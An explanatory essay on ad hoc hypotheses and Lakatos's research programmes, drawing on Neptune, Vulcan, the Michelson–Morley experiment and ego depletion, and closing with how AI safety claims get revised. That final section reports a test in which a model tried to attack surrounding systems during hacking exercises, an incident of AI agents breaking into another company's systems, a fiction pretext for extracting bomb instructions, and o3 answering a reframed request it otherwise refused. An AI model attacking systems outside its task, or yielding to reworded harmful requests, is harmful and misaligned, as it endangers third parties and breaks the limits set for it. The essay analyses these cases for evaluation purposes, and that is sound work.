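Grünbaum found the same difficulty in the case of Neptune. Newton's laws and the accepted list of planets together ruled out a planet beyond Uranus. Once Neptune was added to the list, they ruled out its absence. Each system forbids something the other allows, so the new one does not forbid everything the old one did. To show that it forbids more, we would need another way to compare how much they forbid.

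### The contraction hypothesis

Popper's main example of a bad auxiliary came from the physics of light. In the 1880s most physicists thought that light was a wave in the ether, a medium supposed to fill all space, and that the Earth moved through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along arms at right angles, and reflected them back. The returning halves overlapped and produced bright and dark fringes.

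Suppose both arms have length L, light travels through the ether at speed c and the Earth moves through it at speed v. The ether theory gives these times for the two round trips:

along the direction of motion: (2L/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²)

across it: (2L/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

The trip along the direction of motion takes slightly longer. Rotating the apparatus by 90° swaps the arms, so the fringes should shift. Brown's *The origins of length contraction* gives the expected shift as about 0.4 of a fringe, for arms that multiple reflections had extended to about 11 metres. Michelson and Morley found a shift of less than a twentieth of this, and probably less than a fortieth.

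George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that motion through the ether changes the shape of solid bodies. In the best-known version, a body shrinks in the direction of motion to √(1 − v²/c²) of its original length. If we multiply L in the first formula by this factor, we get the second formula, so the two halves of the beam return together. At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage is only about five parts in a billion. A ruler could not reveal it, because the ruler would shrink too.

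Popper wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and only restored the agreement between theory and experiment. In 1959 Grünbaum showed that this was wrong. Suppose the arm along the direction of motion has length L₁ before it shrinks, and the other arm has a different length, L₂. With the contraction, the round trips differ by

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)).

This is zero at every speed if the arms are equal, but depends on v if they are unequal. Since v should change during the year as the Earth's orbit takes it in different directions through the ether, the contraction hypothesis predicts that an apparatus with unequal arms will show a small shift of the fringes over the months, even if nobody rotates it. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this shift and reported in 1932 that they had not found it.

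Popper admitted his mistake in a footnote, but added that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity and so could illustrate degrees of ad hocness. In *Independent Testability*, Ronald Laymon disputes Grünbaum's correction. He argues that in practice Kennedy and Thorndike's apparatus could not test the ether theory without the contraction. He thinks that if we ignore the practical difficulties, their experiment becomes a version of Michelson and Morley's. So Laymon and Grünbaum also disagree about how much a test must differ from the original to count as independent.

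In 1915 Einstein called it "highly unsatisfactory" to deal with negative results through contrived ad hoc hypotheses, and Lorentz conceded that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial. Schindler quotes both remarks and the historian Gerald Holton's judgement that nobody urged testing the hypothesis's independent predictions to decide whether to accept it. If Holton is right, these physicists can't have used "ad hoc" to mean lacking testable predictions.

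Hans Reichenbach denied in 1925 that the Lorentz contraction was ad hoc. He argued that an arm of the apparatus is shorter than classical physics would predict in both Lorentz's theory and Einstein's (Giovanelli 2017, *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*). He thought both theories needed an account of matter to explain this. Moritz Schlick disagreed and preferred Einstein's theory because it needed no special mechanism for shrinking rods.

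Reichenbach was responding to Dayton Miller, who had just announced that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether from the top of Mount Wilson in California. Reichenbach had divided special relativity into ten axioms, and he argued that Miller's result would refute only one of them, which says that if two lengths are equal when measured with rigid rods, light takes the same time to travel along each and back. This made it a little easier to tell which part of the theory would be at fault, but not whether to trust Miller. Most physicists eventually decided not to trust him, although they had no accepted explanation of his data until Robert Shankland and colleagues offered one in 1954. Several other experiments contradicted Miller's, which gave physicists the kind of reason for doubting an experimenter that Popper's rule requires.

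### Predictions and guiding ideas

Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar distinguished three ways in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc within a research programme, a series of theories built around the same central claims:

1. It makes no new predictions.
2. It makes new predictions, but none of them has been confirmed.
3. It does not fit the guiding ideas that scientists in the programme use to develop their theories.

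The statement about the dark lamp makes no new predictions. The contraction hypothesis does make one, if Grünbaum is right, but Kennedy and Thorndike's experiment did not confirm it. A hypothesis that is ad hoc only because none of its new predictions has been confirmed can stop being ad hoc without anyone changing it. The hypothesis that Neptune existed, for example, had no confirmed new prediction until astronomers found the planet.

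Whether the contraction fitted the guiding ideas of Lorentz's programme is harder to settle. Brown thinks the hypothesis was less ad hoc than people often say. He points out that neither FitzGerald nor Lorentz originally proposed a pure contraction. Michelson and Morley's result requires only that a moving body become shorter relative to its width, which could also happen if it got wider. Both men also argued that since motion through the ether affects electrical forces, it might similarly affect the forces that hold a solid together. This argument fits a programme that tried to explain matter in terms of electricity. But Lorentz admitted in 1895 that there was "no reason" to assume that molecular forces follow the same laws as electrical ones. He had therefore connected the contraction with the rest of his physics only through another assumption that he could not support.

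Confirmed predictions do not always stop scientists from calling a hypothesis ad hoc. The Higgs mechanism explains how elementary particles get their masses. Physicists complained that many of the numbers in it can only be taken from experiments, and that one of them has to be adjusted with implausible precision. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 confirmed the mechanism's most important prediction, and Friederich and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc. Schindler objects that the discovery answered none of the original complaints, as Friederich and colleagues acknowledge.

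Another of Schindler's examples is weaker. A creationist might say that God put fossils in the rocks to test our faith. Any fossil found later agrees with this, so one could say the hypothesis keeps receiving independent support, yet it still looks ad hoc. Schindler concedes that more fossils may not be independent enough to count. They also don't test the hypothesis, because it doesn't rule out any possible fossil.

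### Coherence with accepted theories

Suppose someone introduces a hypothesis to save a theory from contrary data. Schindler proposes that the hypothesis is ad hoc if the data support it but neither the theory nor accepted background theories provide a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. The theories that provide the reason must have empirical support, because otherwise anyone could make up a theory to justify an excuse.

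He illustrates this with Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28° and 47° from the Sun. In Ptolemy's astronomy each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. To keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun, astronomers placed the centres of their small circles on the line from the Earth to the Sun. This matched what they observed, but nothing else in Ptolemy's system explained why the centres stayed there. In Copernicus's system the two planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can't appear far from it.

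A hypothesis can be both ad hoc and correct. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus claimed, nearby stars should seem to shift during the year, but nobody could see this. He replied that the stars were much further away than people thought. Schindler calls this hypothesis ad hoc because it conflicted with the accepted background theories. It was also true, and better telescopes revealed the shift in the nineteenth century.

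But Schindler's definition may not treat the stars and Neptune consistently. He says Neptune was never ad hoc because Newtonian mechanics gave good reason to believe in another planet, given the irregular orbit of Uranus. In the same way, Copernicus's theory gave good reason to believe in distant stars, given that nobody could see them shift. The difference seems to lie in the background beliefs of astronomers, who had no theoretical objection to a planet beyond Uranus but did object to a vastly larger universe. On Schindler's definition, though, a good reason from either the theory or background beliefs is enough to stop a hypothesis from being ad hoc. He could require both, but a new theory often contradicts accepted ideas, and many of its auxiliaries would then be ad hoc for that reason alone.

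Schindler doesn't think scientists should always avoid ad hoc hypotheses. Max Planck assumed that energy comes in separate amounts because this gave the right formula for the radiation from hot bodies. He was unhappy with the assumption, and physicists spent decades looking for a theory that justified it. They would have been wrong to reject it, since they had no better hypothesis that agreed with the measurements.

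Holton and, later, Hunt regard judgements of ad hocness as partly or wholly a matter of taste, because scientists disagree about which hypotheses are ad hoc and sometimes change their minds. Schindler answers that some of these scientists may be mistaken. He also thinks that ad hocness comes in degrees, and that scientists can reasonably differ in how much weight they give each connection between a hypothesis and the rest of what they accept.

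*The magic of ad hoc solutions* (2022) instead defines a solution as ad hoc if no explanation supports it or if it does not diagnose the problem. By this definition, Lambda's condition about 17 edges was ad hoc too.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

A scientist whose prediction fails still has to decide how much less confident to be in the theory. Bayesians treat degrees of confidence as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used this approach to explain how a scientist could reasonably keep believing a theory and put most of the blame on an auxiliary assumption.

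Suppose we give the theory's core claim H a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary A a probability of 0.6, and treat them as independent, so learning that one is true would not change our confidence in the other. We then observe something that H and A together rule out, but that is equally likely under the other three combinations of their truth and falsity. To update, we multiply to get the starting probability of each combination, eliminate the one where H and A are both true, and divide the other three by their total of 0.46 so that they add up to 1.

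| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The probability of H falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while the probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.13. So it is reasonable to blame A, even though the observation refutes only the combination of the two.

The result depends on the numbers and on the assumption that the observation is equally likely under the other three combinations. In each row of the next table, we change one thing and leave the rest as it was.

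| Change | H after the failure | A after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| H starts at 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| A starts at 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| The observation is ten times as likely if H is false as it is if H is true and A is false | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Someone who was undecided about H, or almost sure of A, should therefore blame H more than A. This explains how two scientists can disagree about a rescue without either reasoning badly.

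In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a general formula for dividing the blame, which considers only what we learn from the fact that H and A are not both true. In our original example we learn nothing else. But if a rival theory predicted the observation and H without A makes it very unlikely, the observation also counts against H directly. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks. The last row supports them, because the probability of H falls to 0.26 instead of 0.78 even though the observation refutes the same combination.

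Now suppose the defender replaces A with a new auxiliary, which also has a probability of 0.6, and the new prediction fails in the same way. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of H. If H is true, the failure can happen only if the auxiliary is false, which has a probability of 0.4. If H is false, the failure is possible whether or not the auxiliary is true. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4. After one, two, three and four failures the odds are 3.6, 1.44, 0.58 and 0.23, which correspond to probabilities of 0.78, 0.59, 0.37 and 0.19. H is still more likely true than false after two failures, but not after three.

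This calculation assumes that each new auxiliary is independent of H and of the earlier auxiliaries. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same instrument, so that they are all true if it works and all false if it doesn't. If H is true, the first failure shows that the instrument is broken, and later failures are to be expected. The probability of H stays at 0.78 however many failures follow. The defender should have checked the instrument after the first failure, because using it again provides no more evidence about H.

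A defender can also protect H by choosing auxiliaries that hardly anyone believes. If each auxiliary has a probability of 0.2, a failed prediction multiplies the odds on H by 0.8. Four such failures reduce the probability of H to 0.79, about as much as a single failure does when the auxiliary starts at 0.6. H stays probable because we had little reason to expect the predictions to succeed.

Even when the calculation justifies blaming A, we still have to find a replacement for it. After the first failure in our example, the probability that H is true and A is false is 0.78, but this covers every way in which A could be false. If there are ten equally likely replacements, each has a probability of about 0.08. Astronomers who blamed their list of planets for the failed predictions of Uranus's orbit still had to find out what was missing from the list, and Adams and Le Verrier helped by calculating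 roughly where the new planet should be.

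## Judging a series of rescues as progressive or degenerating

In 1846, Galle in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. In 1859, Le Verrier announced that Mercury's motion did not quite fit Newton's laws either. He again kept the laws and proposed that astronomers had overlooked something, this time inside Mercury's orbit. They searched for about fifty years and never found it.

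We could hardly have praised one proposal and condemned the other based on the two proposals alone. Lakatos (1978) argues in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* that we should judge a whole series of theories, each revised to deal with its predecessor's problems, rather than any single revision.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By 1845 it was about two minutes of arc from its predicted place, roughly a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's law of gravity might not hold exactly at that distance from the Sun. Le Verrier instead worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

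Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. But Le Verrier found 38 seconds of arc per century that this pull could not explain, and in 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43. At that rate, the unexplained motion would take three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun.

Le Verrier considered raising the estimate of Venus's mass by at least a tenth, but that would have made the predictions for the Earth wrong. He instead proposed a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, so close to the Sun that its glare hid them. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a black dot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and calculated an orbit of just under twenty days. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan. Le Verrier estimated its mass at only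 about a seventeenth of Mercury's, so he needed many more such bodies to explain Mercury's motion.

| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| What Le Verrier kept | Newton's laws | Newton's laws |
| What he gave up | The list of known planets | The list of known planets |
| Unexplained error | About 2 minutes of arc in position | 38 seconds of arc per century in the perihelion |
| New prediction | A planet beyond Uranus | One or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit |
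| Result | Found in 1846 | Never found |

The second prediction was vaguer because Mercury's perihelion moves at a steady rate, and a light planet near Mercury would have the same effect as a heavier one near the Sun. By contrast, the errors in Uranus's predicted position had shown roughly where to look for Neptune, which pulled Uranus forward until Uranus overtook it in about 1822 and held it back afterwards.

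Le Verrier's success with Neptune also involved some luck. He estimated its distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when the real figure is 30, and its mass at about twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident. But astronomers in 1859 had good reason to take Vulcan seriously, since Le Verrier had recently succeeded with the same kind of argument.

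Astronomers watched for Vulcan to cross the Sun and saw nothing convincing. During the total eclipse of 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported unknown objects near the Sun, but other observers saw none. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no planet that could explain Mercury's orbit.

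In November 1915 Albert Einstein explained the orbit without any unseen matter. According to his general theory of relativity, a planet's perihelion advances on each orbit by an additional angle (in radians) of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.

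### Why one rescue tells us so little

Lakatos illustrates the problem with an invented story. A Newtonian physicist calculates the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, he suggests that a second, unseen planet is disturbing it. The second planet would be too small for any existing telescope to show, so astronomers spend three years building a bigger one, but they see nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and they send up a satellite to look for it. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Another satellite finds no magnetic field. After that, either he proposes another explanation or everyone forgets the matter.

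Each of the physicist's suggestions would be respectable on its own, because it specifies what to look for and where. We become suspicious only when we see them as a series. Later in the book, Lakatos cites the same story as an example of progress in which every prediction eventually proves correct. He told it differently, but the same three rescues could have led to that ending. If the last satellite had found the magnetic field, this would have explained why the first one missed the cloud, and better instruments might then have revealed the cloud and the planet.

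This approach grew out of Lakatos's work on mathematics. Motterlini (2002), in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, describes a file in Lakatos's papers labelled "Research Programmes as a Continuation of the Method of Proofs and Refutations". In it, Lakatos tries to treat a scientific explanation like Cauchy's proof, and notes that Duhem's problem makes this harder in physics.

### The parts of a research programme

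Successive theories belong to one research programme if they share a hard core, the central claims that scientists in the programme have decided not to give up. The hard core of Newton's programme consists of his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The programme also has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses about, for example, how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how the atmosphere bends their light.

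Lakatos distinguishes two kinds of heuristic, or guide to solving problems, in a programme. Under the negative heuristic, scientists blame the protective belt, not the hard core, when a prediction fails. Le Verrier followed this rule both times, but Airy was ready to break it. The positive heuristic consists of suggestions for developing the belt, and scientists can follow these without waiting for a prediction to fail.

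Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed Sun. He knew this was wrong, because by his third law the planet pulls on the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls on the planet, so the Sun must move too. He therefore let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, at first ignoring the forces between them. Next he replaced the points with balls. According to Lakatos, the mathematical problems this raised were so difficult that they delayed his book by more than ten years. After that he dealt with spinning balls, the planets' pull on each other, and planets that bulge.

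Newton made the early changes in this list without being prompted by observations. He could foresee most of them when he had only the first model, so a planet that departed from that model would not have worried him. Delta, by contrast, changed his definition of a polyhedron only after someone produced another awkward solid.

### Two conditions for progress

Suppose T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the successive theories of a programme. Each keeps everything in its predecessor that observations have not contradicted. Lakatos sets two conditions:

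1. Each new theory predicts something that its predecessor did not. The series is then theoretically progressive.
2. Some of these additional predictions turn out to be true. The series is then empirically progressive.

A series of rescues is progressive if every revision predicts something new and these predictions succeed at least now and then. Otherwise, it is degenerating. Monster-barring predicts nothing new, so it does not count as progress.

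Lakatos gives Halley's comet as an example of progress. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that the comet of 1682 travelled in a long ellipse and would return. Lakatos exaggerates considerably when he writes that Halley calculated the return to the minute. Halley expected it around the end of 1758. Shortly before it appeared, Alexis Clairaut calculated that it would be closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it was closest on 13 March. This was still a striking success, because many people had taken comets for warnings from God, and Kepler had thought that they moved in straight lines and so would never return.

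His main example of degeneration is Marxism. It predicted that the working class would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. These bold predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure after the event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marxism therefore met only the first condition at the start and neither in the end.

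Lakatos had a personal interest in judging Soviet Marxism unscientific. He had worked for the Communist takeover of Hungary before the regime sent him to a prison camp, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a criterion that would give this verdict. His criterion does give it, but because he wanted that result, it is weak evidence that the criterion is a good one.

Lakatos counts a theory as refuted only when a better theory explains what the old one got right and makes additional predictions, some of which prove correct. Mercury's orbit was an unsolved problem for Newton's theory until 1915, when Einstein explained it and it became evidence against the theory. Someone who had dropped Newton's laws in 1859 would have had nothing comparable to replace them with.

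The search for Vulcan met the first condition, since astronomers could say what they should see when Vulcan crossed the Sun or during an eclipse. It did not meet the second. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger suggested that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury, a claim that was harder to check than the existence of a planet. The series looks degenerating.

But Newton's laws had led to successful predictions elsewhere. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel had inferred from the wobbling path of the star Sirius that it had an unseen companion, and in 1862 Alvan Clark saw the companion through a new telescope. If we count all the work based on Newton's laws as one series, it was progressive even though the part about Mercury was degenerating. The two conditions do not settle which series we should judge. Astronomers in 1862 could reasonably have trusted the laws while doubting that Vulcan existed.

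### When a known fact counts as a new prediction

Lakatos originally counted a prediction as novel if it went against what people expected, and especially if a rival theory ruled it out. He thought the best predictions were about facts nobody would have noticed without the theory. But Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers since 1859, so on this view Einstein's theory would get no credit for explaining it. It would get credit only for predictions such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, which astronomers first measured in 1919. This seems wrong, because physicists considered Mercury's orbit excellent evidence for the theory.

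In 1973 Zahar proposed that a known fact can count as novel for a theory if nobody designed the theory to explain it. Lakatos accepted this, and the two used it to defend Copernicus. By the original standard, Copernicus's programme had no confirmed new prediction until astronomers saw the phases of Venus through a telescope, more than sixty years after his death. Lakatos dates this to 1616, though Galileo saw them in 1610.

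By Zahar's standard, he had support from the beginning. Suppose the Earth takes T_E days to go around the Sun and a planet further out takes T days. The Earth overtakes the planet every t days, and each time the planet seems to move backwards for a while. It follows that

1/T = 1/T_E − 1/t.

Mars moves backwards about every 780 days, and from this the equation gives a Martian year of about 687 days. The equation also implies that t, the interval between backward movements, is longer than an Earth year for every outer planet, because otherwise 1/T would be zero or negative, and T is the length of the planet's year. The intervals are 780 days for Mars, 399 for Jupiter and 378 for Saturn. Astronomers had long known this, but in Ptolemy's system they had to adjust the motion of each planet to match, whereas Copernicus derived it from the order of the planets.

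Mercury's orbit is less clearly novel for Einstein's theory in this sense. Lakatos says it played no role in Einstein's original design and calls it an unexpected present from Karl Schwarzschild, who solved the equations exactly. But Einstein had already obtained the 43 seconds by an approximation. He had written to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso had calculated it from an earlier version of the theory. They got only 18 seconds, which Einstein later listed among his reasons for losing confidence in that version.

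Worrall avoids this difficulty by asking what the scientist used rather than what he wanted. On his version, a known fact fully supports a theory if nobody used it to fill in something the theory had left open. Einstein's formula contains the Sun's mass, the speed of light and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit, all of which astronomers had measured for other purposes. Einstein therefore had no number he could adjust to make the answer come out as 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury may have helped to persuade him that he needed different equations, but once he had those equations, he could not choose the motion of its perihelion separately.

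In 1894, for example, Asaph Hall suggested changing Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance, by replacing the exponent 2 with about 2.00000016. This gives the correct motion for Mercury's perihelion, but Hall chose the exponent to produce that result, and he could have chosen another if the perihelion had moved at a different rate. On Worrall's view, we can use Mercury's motion to calculate the exponent if we assume that gravity follows a law of this form, but the motion gives us no reason to believe that assumption.

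Hall's law also predicted that every orbit should turn by about an extra tenth of a second of arc per revolution. The Moon goes around the Earth about 1,337 times in a century, so its orbit should turn by almost 140 seconds more per century than Newton's law implies. In 1903 Ernest Brown showed that the Moon's orbit does not turn by this extra amount.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes saw no reason for it to matter whether a theory or the evidence for it came first. Lakatos rejects their view, but they were right that the date alone proves nothing, and Worrall's version doesn't depend on the date. If Hall had fixed his exponent with a measurement of Mercury that he made the following week, that measurement would have been no better as evidence for his law.

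### How long a defender may persist

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, if we count hydrogen as 1. Chlorine's atomic weight seemed to be 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and improved the methods of purification, but the figure stayed at 35.5. In 1860 Jean Stas gave up and declared the theory groundless. Jean de Marignac replied that the experiments might still be imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages.

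Crookes was right. Physicists later found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights very close to 35 and 37, in a proportion of about three to one, which gives an average weight of about (3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5. Lakatos admits that his account of the programme is tidier than the history, since Prout simply claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was 36. But if chemists had followed a rule of giving every programme forty years to succeed, they would have abandoned this one too early.

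Lakatos therefore sets no time limit, and his friend Paul Feyerabend attacked him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection as a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue for as long as they like, the standard forbids nothing. Feyerabend compared it to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest them. He dedicated his book *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist".

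Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. Scientists may persist with a degenerating programme, but they must admit how badly it is doing, and both sides' scores must be on public display at all times. In a 1971 essay he added that journal editors should generally refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse them money. This sounds very much like advice, and it also brings back the first half of Feyerabend's dilemma, because a programme without money or journals may never recover.

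A Newtonian in 1900 could go on looking for Vulcan, but the requirement to keep an honest record forbade him to say that anyone had confirmed Lescarbault's observation. Other people could then decide whether to join him or pay for his telescope, based on the record, the cost, and what else they could do with the money. The Lick astronomers were already travelling to eclipses to study the Sun's outer atmosphere, so looking for Vulcan at the same time cost them little. Someone who had to build an observatory for the purpose would have needed a better reason.

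This answers the charge that anything is allowed, but it doesn't settle when to stop rescuing a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend, only jokes about how thoroughly Lakatos would demolish him, and regards the problem as unsolved.

Lakatos's own circle soon provided an example of the risk. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, compared the environmental and hereditary programmes for explaining why some groups have higher average IQ scores than others. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn published data from fourteen countries showing that people scored much higher than their parents' or grandparents' generation had. Genes could not have changed enough in that time to explain the rise.

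The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Flynn's data put the environmental programme in the lead. The data show that environments can produce large differences in scores, which some defenders of the other programme had found hard to believe. They do not show what causes the difference between two particular groups alive at the same time. Still, anyone who had stopped funding environmental research because of Urbach's 1974 verdict would have made a mistake. Lakatos could reply that he had always said programmes can recover, but then the verdict gave little guidance about which one to fund.

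Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought Lakatos was largely repeating Kuhn's views in different words. In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they accept a common framework and treat a failed prediction as a puzzle. If a scientist can't solve it, the others blame the scientist and not the framework. They lose confidence in the framework and look for another only when serious failures accumulate. The long search for Vulcan fits this description well, and so does Lakatos's hard core, which scientists protect by agreement.

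Lakatos objected that Kuhn made a change of framework look like a religious conversion, which psychologists might explain but nobody could call right or wrong. He wanted to be able to say that physicists were right to prefer Einstein's theory, because it had predicted more and some of these predictions had come true. He also thought rival programmes usually exist side by side, whereas Kuhn thought one framework normally dominates. Kuhn answered in 1970 that Lakatos had to provide criteria that scientists could apply at the time, not only afterwards, and Feyerabend made the same demand.

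### Earning the right to a defence

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed such a criterion in his 1990 paper *Appraising and Amending Theories*. Lakatos had already cited him and his colleague David Lykken as critics of social scientists who keep inventing auxiliary hypotheses. Meehl accepted that psychologists may sometimes save a theory by blaming an auxiliary, but he thought the theory must first have made successful predictions that would have been a very strange coincidence if it contained no truth. He compared such successes to money in the bank, which the theory's defender can spend when a prediction fails.

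In an earlier paper, Meehl imagined a theory of the weather. Nobody would be impressed if it predicted rain sometime in April. A forecast of rain on exactly seven days would be a little more interesting. If the theory named the seven days and was right about all of them, we would take it seriously, since there are more than two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty.

Meehl also suggested a way of scoring a numerical prediction. Let S be the range of results that we would consider possible without the theory, and I the width of the range that the theory allows. Let D be the distance by which the actual result misses the allowed range, so D is 0 if the prediction succeeds. The score is

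(1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S).

For example, a correlation between two test scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so S = 2. One theory predicts only that the correlation will be positive, which makes I = 1. Another predicts a value between 0.30 and 0.40, which makes I = 0.1.

| Prediction | Actual correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.45 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Between 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
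| Between 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.975 × 0.95 = 0.93 |

The precise theory scores higher for its near miss than the vague one does for being right. This is reasonable, because a correlation we know nothing about is as likely to be positive as negative. Meehl thought that psychologists usually made vague predictions, and that these were even easier to confirm than they looked, because almost everything in psychology is slightly related to everything else. He and Lykken had compared fifteen facts about some 57,000 Minnesota high-school students, such as family background and leisure interests, and found that all 105 pairs were statistically related.

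By Meehl's criterion, Le Verrier was entitled to propose Vulcan. He had predicted Neptune's position to within a degree, and a random guess along the band of sky where planets move would have had a 2 in 360 chance of being that close. This and many other successes gave astronomers a reason to keep Newton's laws in 1859. They had that reason before anyone had looked for Vulcan, when the proposal could not yet be judged progressive. The criterion doesn't specify how quickly failures cancel out past successes, so it does not fully answer Kuhn and Feyerabend. Astronomers also could not have used it to tell that explaining Mercury's orbit, unlike Uranus's, required a new theory of gravity.

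We can apply this distinction to one of psychology's best-known replication problems. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolate biscuits gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while people who had been allowed the chocolate lasted about 19. Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, which resisting the chocolate had partly used up, and called this ego depletion. By 2010 other researchers had collected 198 tests, with an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

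In 2016 a group led by Martin Hagger reported that 23 laboratories had jointly tried to reproduce the effect with 2,141 people. The average effect size was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs blamed the auxiliary assumption that the study's computer task used up people's self-control. They said it had not properly done so, because it did not make people override a habit.

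This defence was testable because it implied that the effect should reappear with a better task. Vohs and colleagues tested this in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, using two procedures chosen with expert advice. In 2021 they reported an average effect of 0.06, again too small to distinguish from zero in the main analysis. When they included people they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. The rescue therefore met Lakatos's first condition but not his second.

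By 2016, far more published studies had supported Baumeister's theory than planets had been discovered using Newton's. But Baumeister's theory usually predicted only that people with depleted self-control would do worse, not by how much. In 2014, Evan Carter and Michael McCullough had argued that the published studies exaggerated the effect, because studies that found nothing were less likely to be published. Meehl would have given the theory little credit for this record. Vohs and her colleagues do deserve some credit for letting 36 laboratories test the excuse and publishing the result.

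## Changing what a safety claim covers

A company that says its chatbot never explains how to make a bomb is making a universal claim, and one conversation can contradict it. Safety claims of this kind have the form

Under conditions D, system M never does H.

D might be "ordinary use by the public", M a particular version of the chatbot, and H "giving usable instructions for a bomb". A counterexample is a run of M (one conversation or task) in which the conditions hold and H happens.

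Suppose a tester says he is writing a thriller and gets the instructions. The company can reply that deceiving a chatbot is not ordinary use, which changes D, or that the answer left out some quantities and so was not usable, which changes H. Or it can dispute the count, for example by arguing that the grading program misclassified the conversation. It can also retrain the chatbot, which changes M, but the claim about the old version remains false.

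Each of these replies, like Delta's definitions, may be right or evasive. We can ask whether the company defined ordinary use beforehand, and whether a stranger could recognise "usable instructions" without knowing which answers had caused trouble. OpenAI, METR and Anthropic do not explain the changes described below in Lakatos's terms, so the comparisons with his classroom are an interpretation.

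Even a claim that has survived its tests depends on the conditions of those tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of its model GPT-6 Astra, based on a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems. Models worked on very hard hacking exercises and could try to attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI says it ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe normal use. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives 48% for Sol, so the two posts probably describe different sets of runs.

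A few days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. If a model fails once in a hundred runs on average, a test of a hundred independent runs will still show no failures about 37% of the time.

### From refusals to safe completions

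OpenAI used to train its models to judge whether a request was harmful, and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company changed this. They asked o3, a model trained in the old way, for the electrical details needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same details more bluntly. The same details carry the same risk however the question is worded, so one of the two responses must have been wrong.

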